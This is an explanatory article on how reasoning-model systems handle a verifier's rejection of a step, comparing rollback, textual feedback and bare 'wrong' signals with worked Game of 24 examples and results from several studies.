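# What to do when a verifier rejects a reasoning step: rollback, textual feedback or a bare "wrong"

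## What are the options when a verifier rejects a step?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its work before it answers. This text, including any calls to outside tools, is its reasoning trace. On a hard problem, the trace can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so a mistake remains part of the input for every later token. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the steps that follow a wrong early decision usually remain coherent with one another and reinforce the error.

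A system can try to catch mistakes while the model is still working. It divides the trace into steps, each a stretch of text that it checks as a unit, such as a calculation, a move in a maze or a call to a booking tool. A verifier, which may be a program or a second model, accepts or rejects each step. If it accepts the step, the model carries on. A rejection is harder to handle because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a failed check leaves open how far to go back, what caused the failure and what to try next. The system can delete the bad step and have the model generate again from an earlier point (rollback), explain in words what is wrong (textual feedback), or tell the model only that something is wrong (a binary signal).

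### Verifiers and their mistakes

The simplest verifiers are ordinary programs. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) stores a maze as a matrix and replays every move the model proposes, so a step through a wall fails at once. For logic puzzles about which neighbour owns which pet, it passes the clues to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true together. For code in Lean, a language for machine-checkable programs and proofs, the compiler is the verifier.

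Other verifiers are trained. A process reward model is a separate network that scores individual reasoning steps. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small adapter on top of the reasoning model and switches it on only to score the step the model has just written. A language-model judge can give its verdict in prose. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) fine-tunes one to compare each step of a question-answering trace with a set of source passages. The judge returns an error category, a diagnosis and advice on how to fix the error.

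These verifiers test for different things. A solver checks whether a step is false, while the adapter of Xiong and colleagues checks whether the steps so far have reduced what they call recoverability, the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from that point. They train the adapter to reject the first step at which recoverability has clearly dropped below a set fraction of its starting value. In one trace they measured, estimated recoverability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, but no single step produced a drop that stood out from the sampling noise. Traces like this are difficult for any method that starts by looking for the first wrong step, because the decline may not come from any one step.

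Many methods begin by finding the first error, which is called localization. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives the standard definition. The verifier checks the first step, then the first two steps together, and so on, and its first "no" marks the location of the error. The definition allows any output after that point, which is sensible because a step that follows correctly from a false one is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. *STRIDE* (2026) applies the same rule to a verifier that comments on each step in words. The earliest comment that identifies a fallacy determines where the model restarts.

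A verifier can err by rejecting a correct step (a false alarm) or accepting a wrong one (a missed error). An exact verifier, which papers often call sound or an oracle, makes neither mistake. Papers on verifiers commonly count acceptance as the "positive" outcome, so their false positive is a missed error and their false negative is a false alarm.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from 58 studies, mostly for checks of final answers during training, so they are only a rough guide to checking steps. Gupta and Joshi think that whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and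 accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) builds on roughly this contrast between strict rules and lenient models by having a language model re-examine only the answers that the rules rejected. But Gupta and Joshi also report a trained scorer that accepted just 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and unit tests for code, which are programs, tend to accept wrong solutions.

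How exact a verifier is also depends on the property it tests. The Lean compiler very reliably detects whether code compiles, but it misses many cases where the code doesn't solve the problem.

### The extract, verify and intervene loop

A verifier needs something definite to check, and an unfinished reasoning trace rarely contains it, because models repeat themselves, only partly commit to ideas and digress. The interwhen system, which Bhat and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research and elsewhere, handles this with three operations: extract, verify and intervene.

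To extract a state that can be checked, the system forks the reasoning trace. After every few paragraphs, it copies the prompt and the whole trace so far into a side stream, closes the thinking there, and appends the beginning of a statement for the model to complete. In the Game of 24, where the task is to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24, the model fills in the expression it has found so far, which takes about twenty tokens. In the logic puzzles, it fills in a machine-readable list of the assignments it treats as certain. The main trace doesn't have to follow a format, because the model itself translates it into a checkable state. This adds a source of error, since the translation may be wrong even where the reasoning is right.

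The verifier takes the extracted state and a list of properties, and returns a yes or no for each property, with a sentence describing the violation for each no. In the Game of 24, the two properties are that the expression uses each of the four numbers exactly once and that it equals 24. In a task about the layout of a town, the solver checks only whether the model's claims contradict the given facts, so a yes can mean either that the facts prove a claim or that they merely permit it. The system lets the model continue in both cases. With some verifiers, a yes is conclusive. A Game of 24 expression that satisfies both properties is a solution, so the system stops the trace and asks for the final answer.

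The system intervenes only when the verifier rejects a step. Because the model keeps generating while the check runs in the background, the system discards everything written after the fork, appends the description of the violation and resumes generation. It allows five such corrections, after which it outputs "No solution" to avoid returning an answer that the verifier has rejected.

The side stream had to contain the faulty text to extract a state from it, so the fork point lies after the fault, and the system discards only what came later. In the algorithm as written, the rejected step stays in the trace with the message below it. A caption in the paper describes the process as rolling the output back and inserting feedback exactly where the error occurred, which a reader could easily take to mean that the error has been removed.

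### Two decisions inside every intervention

The March 2026 version of the interwhen paper briefly lists rollback, textual feedback and binary correct-or-incorrect feedback as examples of how a system could intervene. Bhat and colleagues judge that the right choice depends on how capable the model is, how far the verifier can be trusted and how complex the task is, but they don't compare the options. Their system raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, from 56.1% to 71.6% on writing Lean code. The baselines were the model on its own and methods that sample, search or use a model as critic. None of them kept interwhen's verifier and replaced its message with silence or a bare "wrong".

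The list also mixes two questions. Rollback concerns how much text the system removes, whether nothing, everything after the error, or the error and everything after it. Feedback and binary signals concern how much the system tells the model, which could be nothing, "wrong", the location of the error, the reason, or a hint about the repair. A designer has to decide both, and existing systems combine them in different ways.

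Xiong and colleagues use pure rollback: they discard the rejected step and sample a new one from the unchanged text before it, with no message to the model. Thought-ICS, the method in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), also rolls back without a message, but only after a check has rejected the final answer. It asks the model to find the first wrong thought in its own trace, cuts the trace just before that thought and generates again. A variant, Thought-ICS-F, makes the same cut but gives the model the reasoning from the check and the error search for its new attempt.

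In Kwon and colleagues' system, the model receives a diagnosis and guidance, revises the step and continues from the corrected text, so later steps build only on the new version. The feedback is necessary because the system runs at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Resampling from the same text without feedback would reproduce the rejected step.

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models revise whole proofs using diagnostics from a verifier and a solver. The share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% without feedback to 79.7% with it, over 1,000 combinations of model and task. This comparison doesn't show how much of that rise a bare "wrong" would have achieved.

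| Text the system removes | Says nothing | Says "wrong" | Gives the location | Gives the reason | Adds a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* | – |
| Everything after the error | – | – | – | – | Bhat and colleagues |
| The error too | Xiong and colleagues | – | – | Samanta and colleagues (Thought-ICS-F) | Kwon and colleagues |

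Some of the empty cells are empty for good reason. Removing nothing and saying nothing is not an intervention. Once the system has deleted the error, a bare "wrong" or a bare location makes little sense because the model can no longer see what it refers to. No designer would choose to remove only the text after the error and give no feedback, since the model would continue from its own mistake. Systems do this by accident, however, when they locate the error at a step later than the first wrong one. Samanta and colleagues call the remaining text an erroneous prefix. A cut early enough to leave no error behind produces a clean prefix.

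Systems that use rollback can differ in what they show the model after a rejection. Interwhen and Thought-ICS both roll back, but Interwhen also explains the violation and leaves the rejected step visible, while Thought-ICS does neither. An experiment showing that one of them works is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### One puzzle, three interventions

The puzzle is to make 24 from 1, 5, 5 and 5, an example that Bhat and colleagues use to introduce the game. A solution is 5 × (5 − 1/5), because 5 − 1/5 is 4.8 and five times 4.8 is 24. Suppose that a model finds this expression and then slips:

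```
1  I need 24 from 1, 5, 5, 5.
2  Try 5 × (5 − 1/5).
3  5 − 1/5 = 4.6.
4  5 × 4.6 = 23.
5  That is not 24, so drop this expression.
```

Only the calculation in line 3 is wrong. Line 4 is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and line 5 is a reasonable conclusion from line 4. But the error does no harm until line 5, where the model abandons the right answer. Suppose also that a verifier checks each calculation and rejects line 3, but returns its verdict just after the model finishes line 5.

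After pure rollback, the trace looks like this:

```
1  I need 24 from 1, 5, 5, 5.
2  Try 5 × (5 − 1/5).
```

The rollback has removed the false conclusion and kept the good idea, but the model has no sign that anything happened. It may now write 4.8 and finish, or write 4.6 again. A lot also depends on the size of the steps. If the system had treated lines 2 to 4 as one step, the rollback would have removed the idea along with the error, and the model would have had to find it again.

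With textual feedback and no deletion, the whole trace stays and a message follows:

```
1  I need 24 from 1, 5, 5, 5.
2  Try 5 × (5 − 1/5).
3  5 − 1/5 = 4.6.
4  5 × 4.6 = 23.
5  That is not 24, so drop this expression.
6  Wait, line 3 is wrong. 5 − 1/5 is not 4.6; one fifth is 0.2.
```

The message contains a location, a reason and a hint, though a designer could include only the location, or the location and the reason. A model that receives all three is very unlikely to repeat the mistake, but it still has to work out that the correction also invalidates line 5, and return to an expression it has just rejected in its own text.

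A binary signal leaves the same five lines in place and adds much less:

```
1  I need 24 from 1, 5, 5, 5.
2  Try 5 × (5 − 1/5).
3  5 − 1/5 = 4.6.
4  5 × 4.6 = 23.
5  That is not 24, so drop this expression.
6  Wait, that is wrong.
```

"That" could refer to the subtraction, the product, the decision to drop the expression, or the expression itself. If the model takes it to mean the expression, the feedback matches what the model had already concluded, and the model moves on. The same word would have been far more useful right after line 3, because its position would have shown where the error was.

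Unlike a verifier of calculations, interwhen's own check for this game evaluates the candidate expression and ignores the model's arithmetic. On the same trace, if the fork comes just after line 2 and the model reports 5 × (5 − 1/5), the program computes 24, confirms the solution and ends the search before the slip can do any harm. If the fork comes later, when the model has moved on to, say, (5 − 1) × 5 + 5, the program computes 25 and correctly rejects it. The model then receives the standard message not to reuse the failed expression "or any expression I have already tried", which includes the correct answer, 5 × (5 − 1/5).

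## How does rollback work, and how far back should it go?

After a pure rollback, the model continues from the prefix, the text the system kept. The new attempt can differ from the old one because the system draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. A higher temperature makes less likely tokens come up more often, which can lead to better steps or worse ones. Samanta and colleagues use a temperature of 0.5 in their experiments with Thought-ICS.

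### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each redraw independently leads to a correct trace with probability p, and an exact verifier recognizes a correct one. All k redraws fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3, at least one of five redraws succeeds 83% of the time.

Now suppose the system cut too late, so an earlier error remains in the prefix and lowers p to 0.05. Five redraws succeed only 23% of the time, and reaching 83% again would take 35. These values of p are illustrative, but they show that where the system cuts can matter far more than how many times it redraws.

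Real retries do worse than the formula predicts, largely because p varies from problem to problem. A model that solves a third of its problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest would have an average p of 0.3, but five redraws would still leave two thirds of the problems unsolved. A system also rolls back only after a failure, so it retries low-p problems disproportionately often.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, reports results for two coding agents that started afresh on each attempt. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 86.7% within five attempts, but USEagent solved 49.5%. For OpenHands, the prediction was 79.0% and the result was 44.1%. Yang attributes both gaps to some tasks being harder than others.

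Switching models doesn't remove the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models attempted 280 chains of twenty coding requests. On the first attempt, all ten failed to complete the same 44 chains. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of such chains would have been 0.2. Nineteen chains were still incomplete after every model had tried them eight times.

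The same tendency appears when the model redraws from partway through its own reasoning. On problems that needed more than one correction, Samanta and colleagues found that 47.4% of consecutive attempts ended in the same answer and about 40% of corrections returned to the original wrong answer. These figures exclude problems that the model fixed at the first redraw, so they probably overstate how often a typical redraw repeats a mistake.

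### Letting the model choose the cut

Checking the final answer doesn't locate the error, so the rollback point has to come from another source. Tyen and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can correct a trace when told where the error is. Samanta and colleagues, at Meta and Columbia University, later asked whether a model could find the error on its own.

The December 2026 version of their paper covers eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The six benchmarks contain competition mathematics, word problems, common-sense questions and graduate-level science. In the main experiment, an exact check compares each final answer with the known solution.

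The model writes one step per paragraph. If the final answer is wrong, the system shows the model its steps as a numbered list and reveals that the answer is wrong, but not where the error is. The model must name the first step it can't justify from the problem and the earlier steps, without solving the problem again. The system can cut the solution back and generate the removed part again up to ten times.

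Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of that rise comes from having an exact checker and many attempts. Llama 8B, for instance, went from 21% to 67% on science questions with four options, and a model could make some of that gain by trying other options until the checker accepted one.

The comparison with unstructured traces is a better test of localization because it uses the same checker. Samanta and colleagues joined the same first attempts into continuous text, asked the model to quote the passage where the error began, and cut the text there. Numbered steps led to 34% more corrections than continuous text. The table pools all six benchmarks, and its last column covers only traces where both methods produced a usable location.

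| Model | First attempt correct | After corrections, continuous text | After corrections, numbered steps | Unusable locations, continuous text | Cuts after the first error, numbered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 28% | 45% | 57% | 46% | 49% |
| Llama 8B | 32% | 56% | 63% | 19% | 38% |
| Llama 70B | 62% | 76% | 77% | 5% | 33% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 54% | 65% | 58% | 66% |
| Qwen 14B | 57% | 73% | 75% | 18% | 30% |
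| Qwen 32B | 61% | 75% | 76% | 11% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 58% | 75% | 80% | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65% | 80% | 83% | 21% | 8% |

About 70% of the extra corrections come from the three smallest models, and two of those failed about half the time to quote a passage that the system could find. So the experiment partly tests whether a small model can copy its own text accurately. Where both methods gave a usable location, numbered steps had a modest advantage among models of 14B parameters and above, which cut too late 25% of the time with them and 30% without.

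Within each family, larger models locate errors better. Across the eight models, 36% to 90% of cuts in numbered traces left a clean prefix, compared with 17% to 67% in continuous text. The family also matters, as GPT-OSS 20B cut too late half as often as the much larger Llama 70B. Cutting too early still leaves a clean prefix, so a model could score perfectly by always cutting at step 1, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference location.

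Redraws from clean prefixes reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as redraws from erroneous ones. At that ratio, if a redraw from a clean prefix succeeds 30% of the time, one from an erroneous prefix succeeds about 11% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five redraws succeeds drops from 83% to 44%. The prefix may not explain the whole difference, because a model may locate errors best on the problems it is also best at solving. In continuous text, the gain from a clean prefix was only 7.7 percentage points. The same group later built a training method on these cuts and reported in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) that clean prefixes led to corrections nearly twice as often as erroneous ones.

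All these figures depend on labels for the first error in each trace, which came from three frontier models, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, rather than from humans. Each label is the step the majority chose, or the median step if all three differed. All three agreed on 68% of traces. Random mistakes in the labels would tend to shrink the gap between clean and erroneous prefixes, so they are unlikely to have created it. Mistakes the models share are a bigger worry, since all three come from one company.

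### Cutting one step too late

One of the paper's examples shows the effect of an erroneous prefix. Qwen 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines in space with direction (2, −9, −2), one through (3, −10, 1) and the other through (−5, −3, 6).

The model correctly noted in its first two steps that the lines were parallel and found the vector that connects the two points, (−8, 7, 5). The distance between the lines is the length of the part of this vector at right angles to them. In step 3, however, the model planned to choose some vector at right angles to the lines and measure how far the connecting vector extends along it. This would work in a plane, where only one such direction exists, but in space there are infinitely many, and nearly all of them give too small a distance.

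In step 4 the model chose one of these vectors, and its final answer was √16337/35, about 3.65. When told that this was wrong, it identified step 4 as the error. The system removed step 4 and everything after it, but kept step 3. When the model generated step 4 again, it chose a different vector and got 59√85/85, about 6.40.

The retry kept step 3, so it could succeed only if the model happened to choose the one right direction or abandoned its own plan. It still looked like a new attempt because the calculation and the answer had changed. After the second failure, the model attributed the failure to step 3. With that step removed, it used the standard formula for the distance from a point to a line and got √4361/√89, which equals 7.

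### Choosing the depth

Cutting too early also lowers the chance of success, because the model has to redo correct steps and may get them wrong. Suppose a ten-step solution has its first error at step 8 and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If the system cuts just before step 8, three steps remain and a redraw succeeds with probability 0.9³, or 73%. If it restarts from step 1, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Each unnecessary step reduces the chance of success a little, whereas cutting just after the error leaves it in place and can make success almost impossible. When the error's location is uncertain, this favours cutting a step or two earlier than the best guess.

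*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns the trade-off into a rule for agents, which are models that work through a task by taking actions. The system saves a checkpoint before each action and, after a failure, returns to the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause. Picking out a single faulty step in a long trace is unreliable, so a language model first identifies a stretch that probably contains the cause, then compares short summaries of the checkpoints within it.

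Another approach is to roll back after repeated failures at the same step. In *HeteroReason* (2026), a small, fast model drafts each step and a larger one replaces drafts that score badly. If the replacement also scores badly, the system assumes the problem is probably in the earlier text and returns to an accepted step two or three places back. It does this at most five times per problem.

The retry formula supports this reasoning. Suppose p is 0.3 for a clean prefix and 0.05 for an erroneous one, as before, and the system is initially 80% confident that its prefix is clean. After five failed redraws, that confidence should fall to 46%. A sixth attempt from the same place is then less likely to succeed than the first was, so going back further becomes more attractive. Going back further also helps when the prefix contains no false statement but has led the model into a poor approach, as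 in the trace from Xiong and colleagues where the chance of recovery declined without any single bad step.

Rollback should sometimes discard the whole prefix, including the valid steps. In *REPOT*, Mazaheri (2026) had models write plans for puzzles such as stacking blocks, and a program replayed each plan up to the first illegal move. The model then got one more call under one of two conditions. It either continued from the last valid position, with the error message, or started over.

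Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 87.7% of the puzzles when it continued and 84.1% when it restarted. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off did better when it restarted, solving 68.0% against 61.4%. Among the open models, which were tested on fewer puzzles, Gemma 4 gained 15 points from continuing and Nemotron-3 Nano lost 23. Continuing did better where failed plans had a long valid opening, which makes sense, since there is more correct work to save. Mazaheri also proposes restarting whenever less than 15% of the plan is valid, but this threshold was chosen in advance and has not yet been compared with others.

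How much a restart wastes also depends on when the failure occurs. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), repeating only the interrupted turn after a late tool failure used 20.2% less energy per successful goal than starting over. After early failures, the difference was too small to distinguish from the variation between tasks.

### What errors do when they stay in view

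Deleting a mistake is useful only if models can't ignore it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs almost no thought. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and at every turn it looks up a new word and adds its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each update against the total the model had just given, so an earlier error did not make a later correct addition count as wrong.

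Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The history was equally long in every condition, so length alone can't explain the drop. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, got worse after a faulty one. For models that answered without reasoning first, removing the earlier history reduced the effect, while asking them to check their answers did not fully solve it.

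Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, they saw only their earlier answers, because the system had removed the reasoning behind them. A step rejected in the middle of a trace is reasoning that the model is still using, so this result doesn't show that reasoning models can do without rollback.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that situation in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two complete but wrong solutions, told them to check these first, and compared the results with attempts from a clean start. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS 20B dropped from 52% to 18% when shown one wrong solution. GPT-5 hardly changed on the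 2024 problems and lost about six points on the 2025 ones.

In the Game of 24, the models did more than copy the wrong answer. Their new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts from a clean start were. Cheng and colleagues measured this by drawing each expression as a tree of operations and counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Stating outright that the solution was wrong did not remove the drop in accuracy. Even when GPT-OSS 20B correctly judged the solution to be wrong, it did much worse than from a clean start, whereas the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than before.

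Models also simply copy earlier mistakes. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing earlier mistakes, and more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found the same in tool calls by six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the transcript included the call that had just failed and its error message, the average probability of that call among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the presence of the call itself, whatever the message said.

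Yang tries to measure this contamination across whole attempts, but the evidence is weaker. Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent, reports solving 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Yang infers that each retry had only an 11.3% chance of success because the failed attempts stayed in the context. But Yang's model has one adjustable number and only one result to match, so its close fit is little evidence that it is right. The agents that started afresh fell even further below the simple formula. Uneven task difficulty could also explain Verdent's shortfall.

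These experiments make a good case for deletion when the model is small or the error is a piece of reasoning. The case is weaker for the best models. Most of the experiments also used whole wrong solutions or long records of mistakes, so one wrong step in an otherwise sound trace may do less damage.

### What deletion throws away

Pure rollback also has a built-in limit. The model reads the same prefix each time, so p stays the same however often it fails.

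Gumaan reports an extreme case in which rollback made a small model repeat its mistakes more often. When failed calls stayed in the transcript, 31% of the model's failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When the system deleted each failed call before the retry, 80% did. The experiment covered only one model, with half a billion parameters, on 24 tasks at temperature zero. Gumaan notes that random sampling would restore some variation between retries, so the result is evidence against rollback at or near temperature zero but much weaker evidence about rollback at 0.5.

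Preventing repetition didn't help the model solve more tasks, because it also needed guidance on what to do differently. When Gumaan blocked the model from writing any string that had already failed, exact repeats fell to 8%, but the share of tasks it solved stayed at 42%.

A failed attempt may also contain evidence that no retry can work. If a tool refuses a request because the user lacks permission, the right response is to stop and report it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models on several kinds of tool error. When the system replaced the failed exchange with a note describing it, Llama models showed what the researchers call a severe stopping failure. Keeping the exchange and putting the same note in a new user turn avoided this, though that arrangement wasn't the best for every model. Deletion is even riskier when the rejected step has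 already changed something outside the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that in this case a cleaned-up record can leave an agent worse off than an untouched one.

A system can delete the failed text and still keep the lessons from it. After each rollback, Yu and colleagues give the agent a short memory containing the goal, facts learned about the environment, routes already tried and the reason the last attempt failed. They leave out any description of the agent's current state because the rollback has made it false. For example, once the agent is back at the entrance, it can still use a note that a door is locked, but a note that it is holding the key could make it fail again. Their full method, which also decides when to roll back and how far, raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

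## How does textual feedback work, and where should it be placed?

The short memory that Yu and colleagues give their agent after a rollback is a form of textual feedback. Unlike pure rollback, a message changes the model's input, which changes the probability of every possible next step. How much the message helps depends on its content and possibly on where the system puts it.

### What a message can contain

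In the Game of 24 example, the model wrote 5 − 1/5 = 4.6 on line 3. A verifier could respond to that line in more or less detail:

| Content | Message about line 3 | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Line 3 is wrong. | A verdict on each step |
| Violated rule | The two sides of line 3 should be equal. | A list of explicit rules |
| Contradicting values | The left side is 4.8 and the right side is 4.6. | A way to compute the step |
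| Diagnosis | You used 0.4 for one fifth. | A theory of how the error arose |
| Guidance | Write 4.8, then return to the expression in line 2. | Some idea of the solution |

A simple program can fill the first three rows. The last two usually require a language model, because a program that computes 4.8 and 4.6 can't determine whether the model being checked misread the fraction or made a mistake in the subtraction. These rows also add a source of error, since a diagnosis can be wrong even when the rejection is right.

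More detailed feedback isn't always more helpful. Here the contradicting values already include the correct answer, 4.8. In the logic puzzles, interwhen's message lists the assignments that contradict the clues, but the model still has to work out which clue they break and what to replace them with.

Guidance can also mislead the model. When Lean code fails to compile, interwhen's message includes the compiler's errors, some advice on syntax and the model's earlier failed attempts, followed by a request for a fundamentally different algorithm or data structure. But Bhat and colleagues observe that the model struggles mostly with Lean's syntax, not the logic of the problems, so a model that follows this request may discard a sound algorithm because of a syntax error.

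Telling a model where its error is helps only if the model can find that place. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a finished reasoning trace into a small formal language in which every step declares what it depends on. A program recomputes the calculations, and a language model judges the steps that the program can't check. If the trace fails, the feedback gives a step number, the type of error or the violated constraint, and an explanation. One example is "Step 12's computation yields 42, but the state declares x=35".

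The system then asks the model to try again, up to five times. In the algorithm as written, the new request contains the question and the feedback but not the old trace, so "Step 12" would refer to text that isn't in the request. The translation may also split one original step into several, so the numbers might not match even if the trace were included. The explanation may make up for this by describing the step.

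With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking as both solver and judge, the method still solved 27 of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, compared with 25 for the model alone, and raised success on 300 robot-planning tasks from 60% to 89%. Zhong and colleagues didn't vary the content of the message, so these results can't show which part of the message the model used.

### When the message contains the answer

Kwon and colleagues varied the content of their verifier's messages, which consist of a verdict, a diagnosis and guidance. In one example, the question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The model places Lake Eden in New York because one passage describes a town there called Eden. The verdict is "Contradictory", the diagnosis is that another passage places the lake in Alberta, Canada, and the guidance is to state that the lake is in Alberta, so the model only has to copy the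 correction.

They then removed either the diagnosis or the guidance. The table gives average accuracy over three sets of questions.

| Model | No verifier | Diagnosis only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 81.9% | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 77.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% |

Guidance alone did nearly as well as the full message, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that explaining what went wrong is not enough. But their verifier also gives guidance after correct steps, about what to look up next, and the model is instructed to put this guidance first. Removing the guidance therefore probably removes a running plan for the whole solution as well as the hints about errors.

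The verifier may also be doing much of the question answering itself. Across the five models in the main experiment, accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 80.7% without the verifier and from 84.3% to 86.3% with it. Kwon and colleagues take this convergence as a sign that the gains come from verification and not from any particular model, but it could also occur if the verifier, which reads the same passages, often supplied the missing fact. This possibility doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers, but it makes the results much weaker evidence that models can use explanations to correct their own reasoning. Kwon and colleagues also report that models sometimes failed to follow even accurate guidance.

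### Where the message goes

A chat model's input is a sequence of turns, with markers that separate the user's text, tool results and the model's own writing. A system that controls generation can put feedback in any of the three.

The verifier can give feedback in the model's own voice by adding a sentence such as "Wait, that expression does not work" to the unfinished reasoning. The model then continues reasoning as if it had found the mistake itself, much as reasoning models do when they correct themselves without help. However, the model may treat the correction as one of its own thoughts and question or drop it.

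A user message makes the source of the correction explicit. Bhat and colleagues suggest that it may also carry more weight, because a model may have learned to obey users more than its own earlier text. However, the system has to end the model's turn before sending the message, which interrupts the reasoning. Some systems also remove a model's reasoning once its turn ends, as happened in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. In such a system, moving the feedback into a user message would delete the reasoning it refers to, perhaps unintentionally.

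When the rejected step is a tool call, the feedback can take the place of the tool's result. This is a natural place for it because agents already get ordinary error messages there.

The main evidence on placement comes from Bhat and colleagues, who observed "stronger adherence to feedback" on the Lean tasks when it came as a user message. They therefore gave feedback as user messages on those tasks and wrote it in the model's own voice on the others. They give no figures for the difference.

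The messages they print don't divide so neatly either. In the Lean tasks, a user message reports the failed code, and the system then begins the model's next turn with "It seems my code failed to compile", which combines both placements. In the logic puzzles, the feedback is a labelled block inside the reasoning and isn't written in the model's voice. The instructions for those puzzles also include a warning that feedback from the user may arrive. In the Game of 24, the system responds to a mistake found during the reasoning with a first-person "Wait", and to a mistake in the final expression with a labelled block worded as outside feedback to the model.

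The task, wording, message length and position therefore all change together. The Lean messages are long technical reports that would read oddly as a model's own thoughts, so the advantage of placing feedback in a user message may not extend to a one-line correction.

A controlled test of placement would change only the position of the feedback, keeping its content and the rejected text the same. None of the groups discussed in this section, including Bhat and colleagues, reports one. Woo and colleagues' experiment on tool errors comes close, but it changed both the position of the error note and what the model could still see. Even a careful test would have to change some wording, because "I made an error" in the model's own reasoning would become "you made an error" in a user's message.

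### A checker that reports two numbers

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) tested feedback phrased as a short message in the model's own voice. The system checks algebra while the model is writing it. Pattern-matching rules pick out each completed equation and split a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c.

Many equations in a derivation don't claim that two things are always equal, so the system doesn't check them. It skips equations with a single symbol on one side, which are usually definitions, and equations whose two sides contain different symbols, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which is a condition to solve. For the rest, the algebra library SymPy substitutes sample numbers for any variables and compares the two sides. If SymPy can't evaluate an equation in time, the model continues.

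If the values disagree, the system stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a correction. The sample message begins "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the two sides as −0.193147 and 0.140186, and ends "Let me redo that step." The wrong line stays in the trace because the message refers to it. The system makes at most three corrections per problem.

The message gives a location and two contradicting values, but it doesn't include a diagnosis or a repair, or identify which side is wrong. The values may still help the model find the error. In the sample they differ by 0.333333, which suggests that a term of one third was omitted or added by mistake.

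Each check takes about 25 milliseconds of processor time. The system discards only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average, depending on the model, so there is hardly any rollback, and the experiment comes close to comparing a message against no intervention.

The checker tests each equation by itself, without reference to the problem or the earlier steps, so it misses a misread question, a poor strategy or a correct calculation based on a false premise. It also skips anything that looks like a definition, so it would miss a wrong value in a line such as x = 5/2.

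Elimelech and colleagues used 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a symbolic mathematics benchmark they had built earlier. Three open models attempted each problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker | Answers corrected at least once | Gain on flagged answers | Problems solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
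| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points | 796 → 958 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points | 428 → 451 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points | 254 → 255 |

The models wrote 6–7% more tokens with the checker, mostly because they reworked the faulty step after a correction. The smallest model gained 1.4 points overall, only a little more than the 1.0-point uncertainty that Elimelech and colleagues report for its accuracy with the checker.

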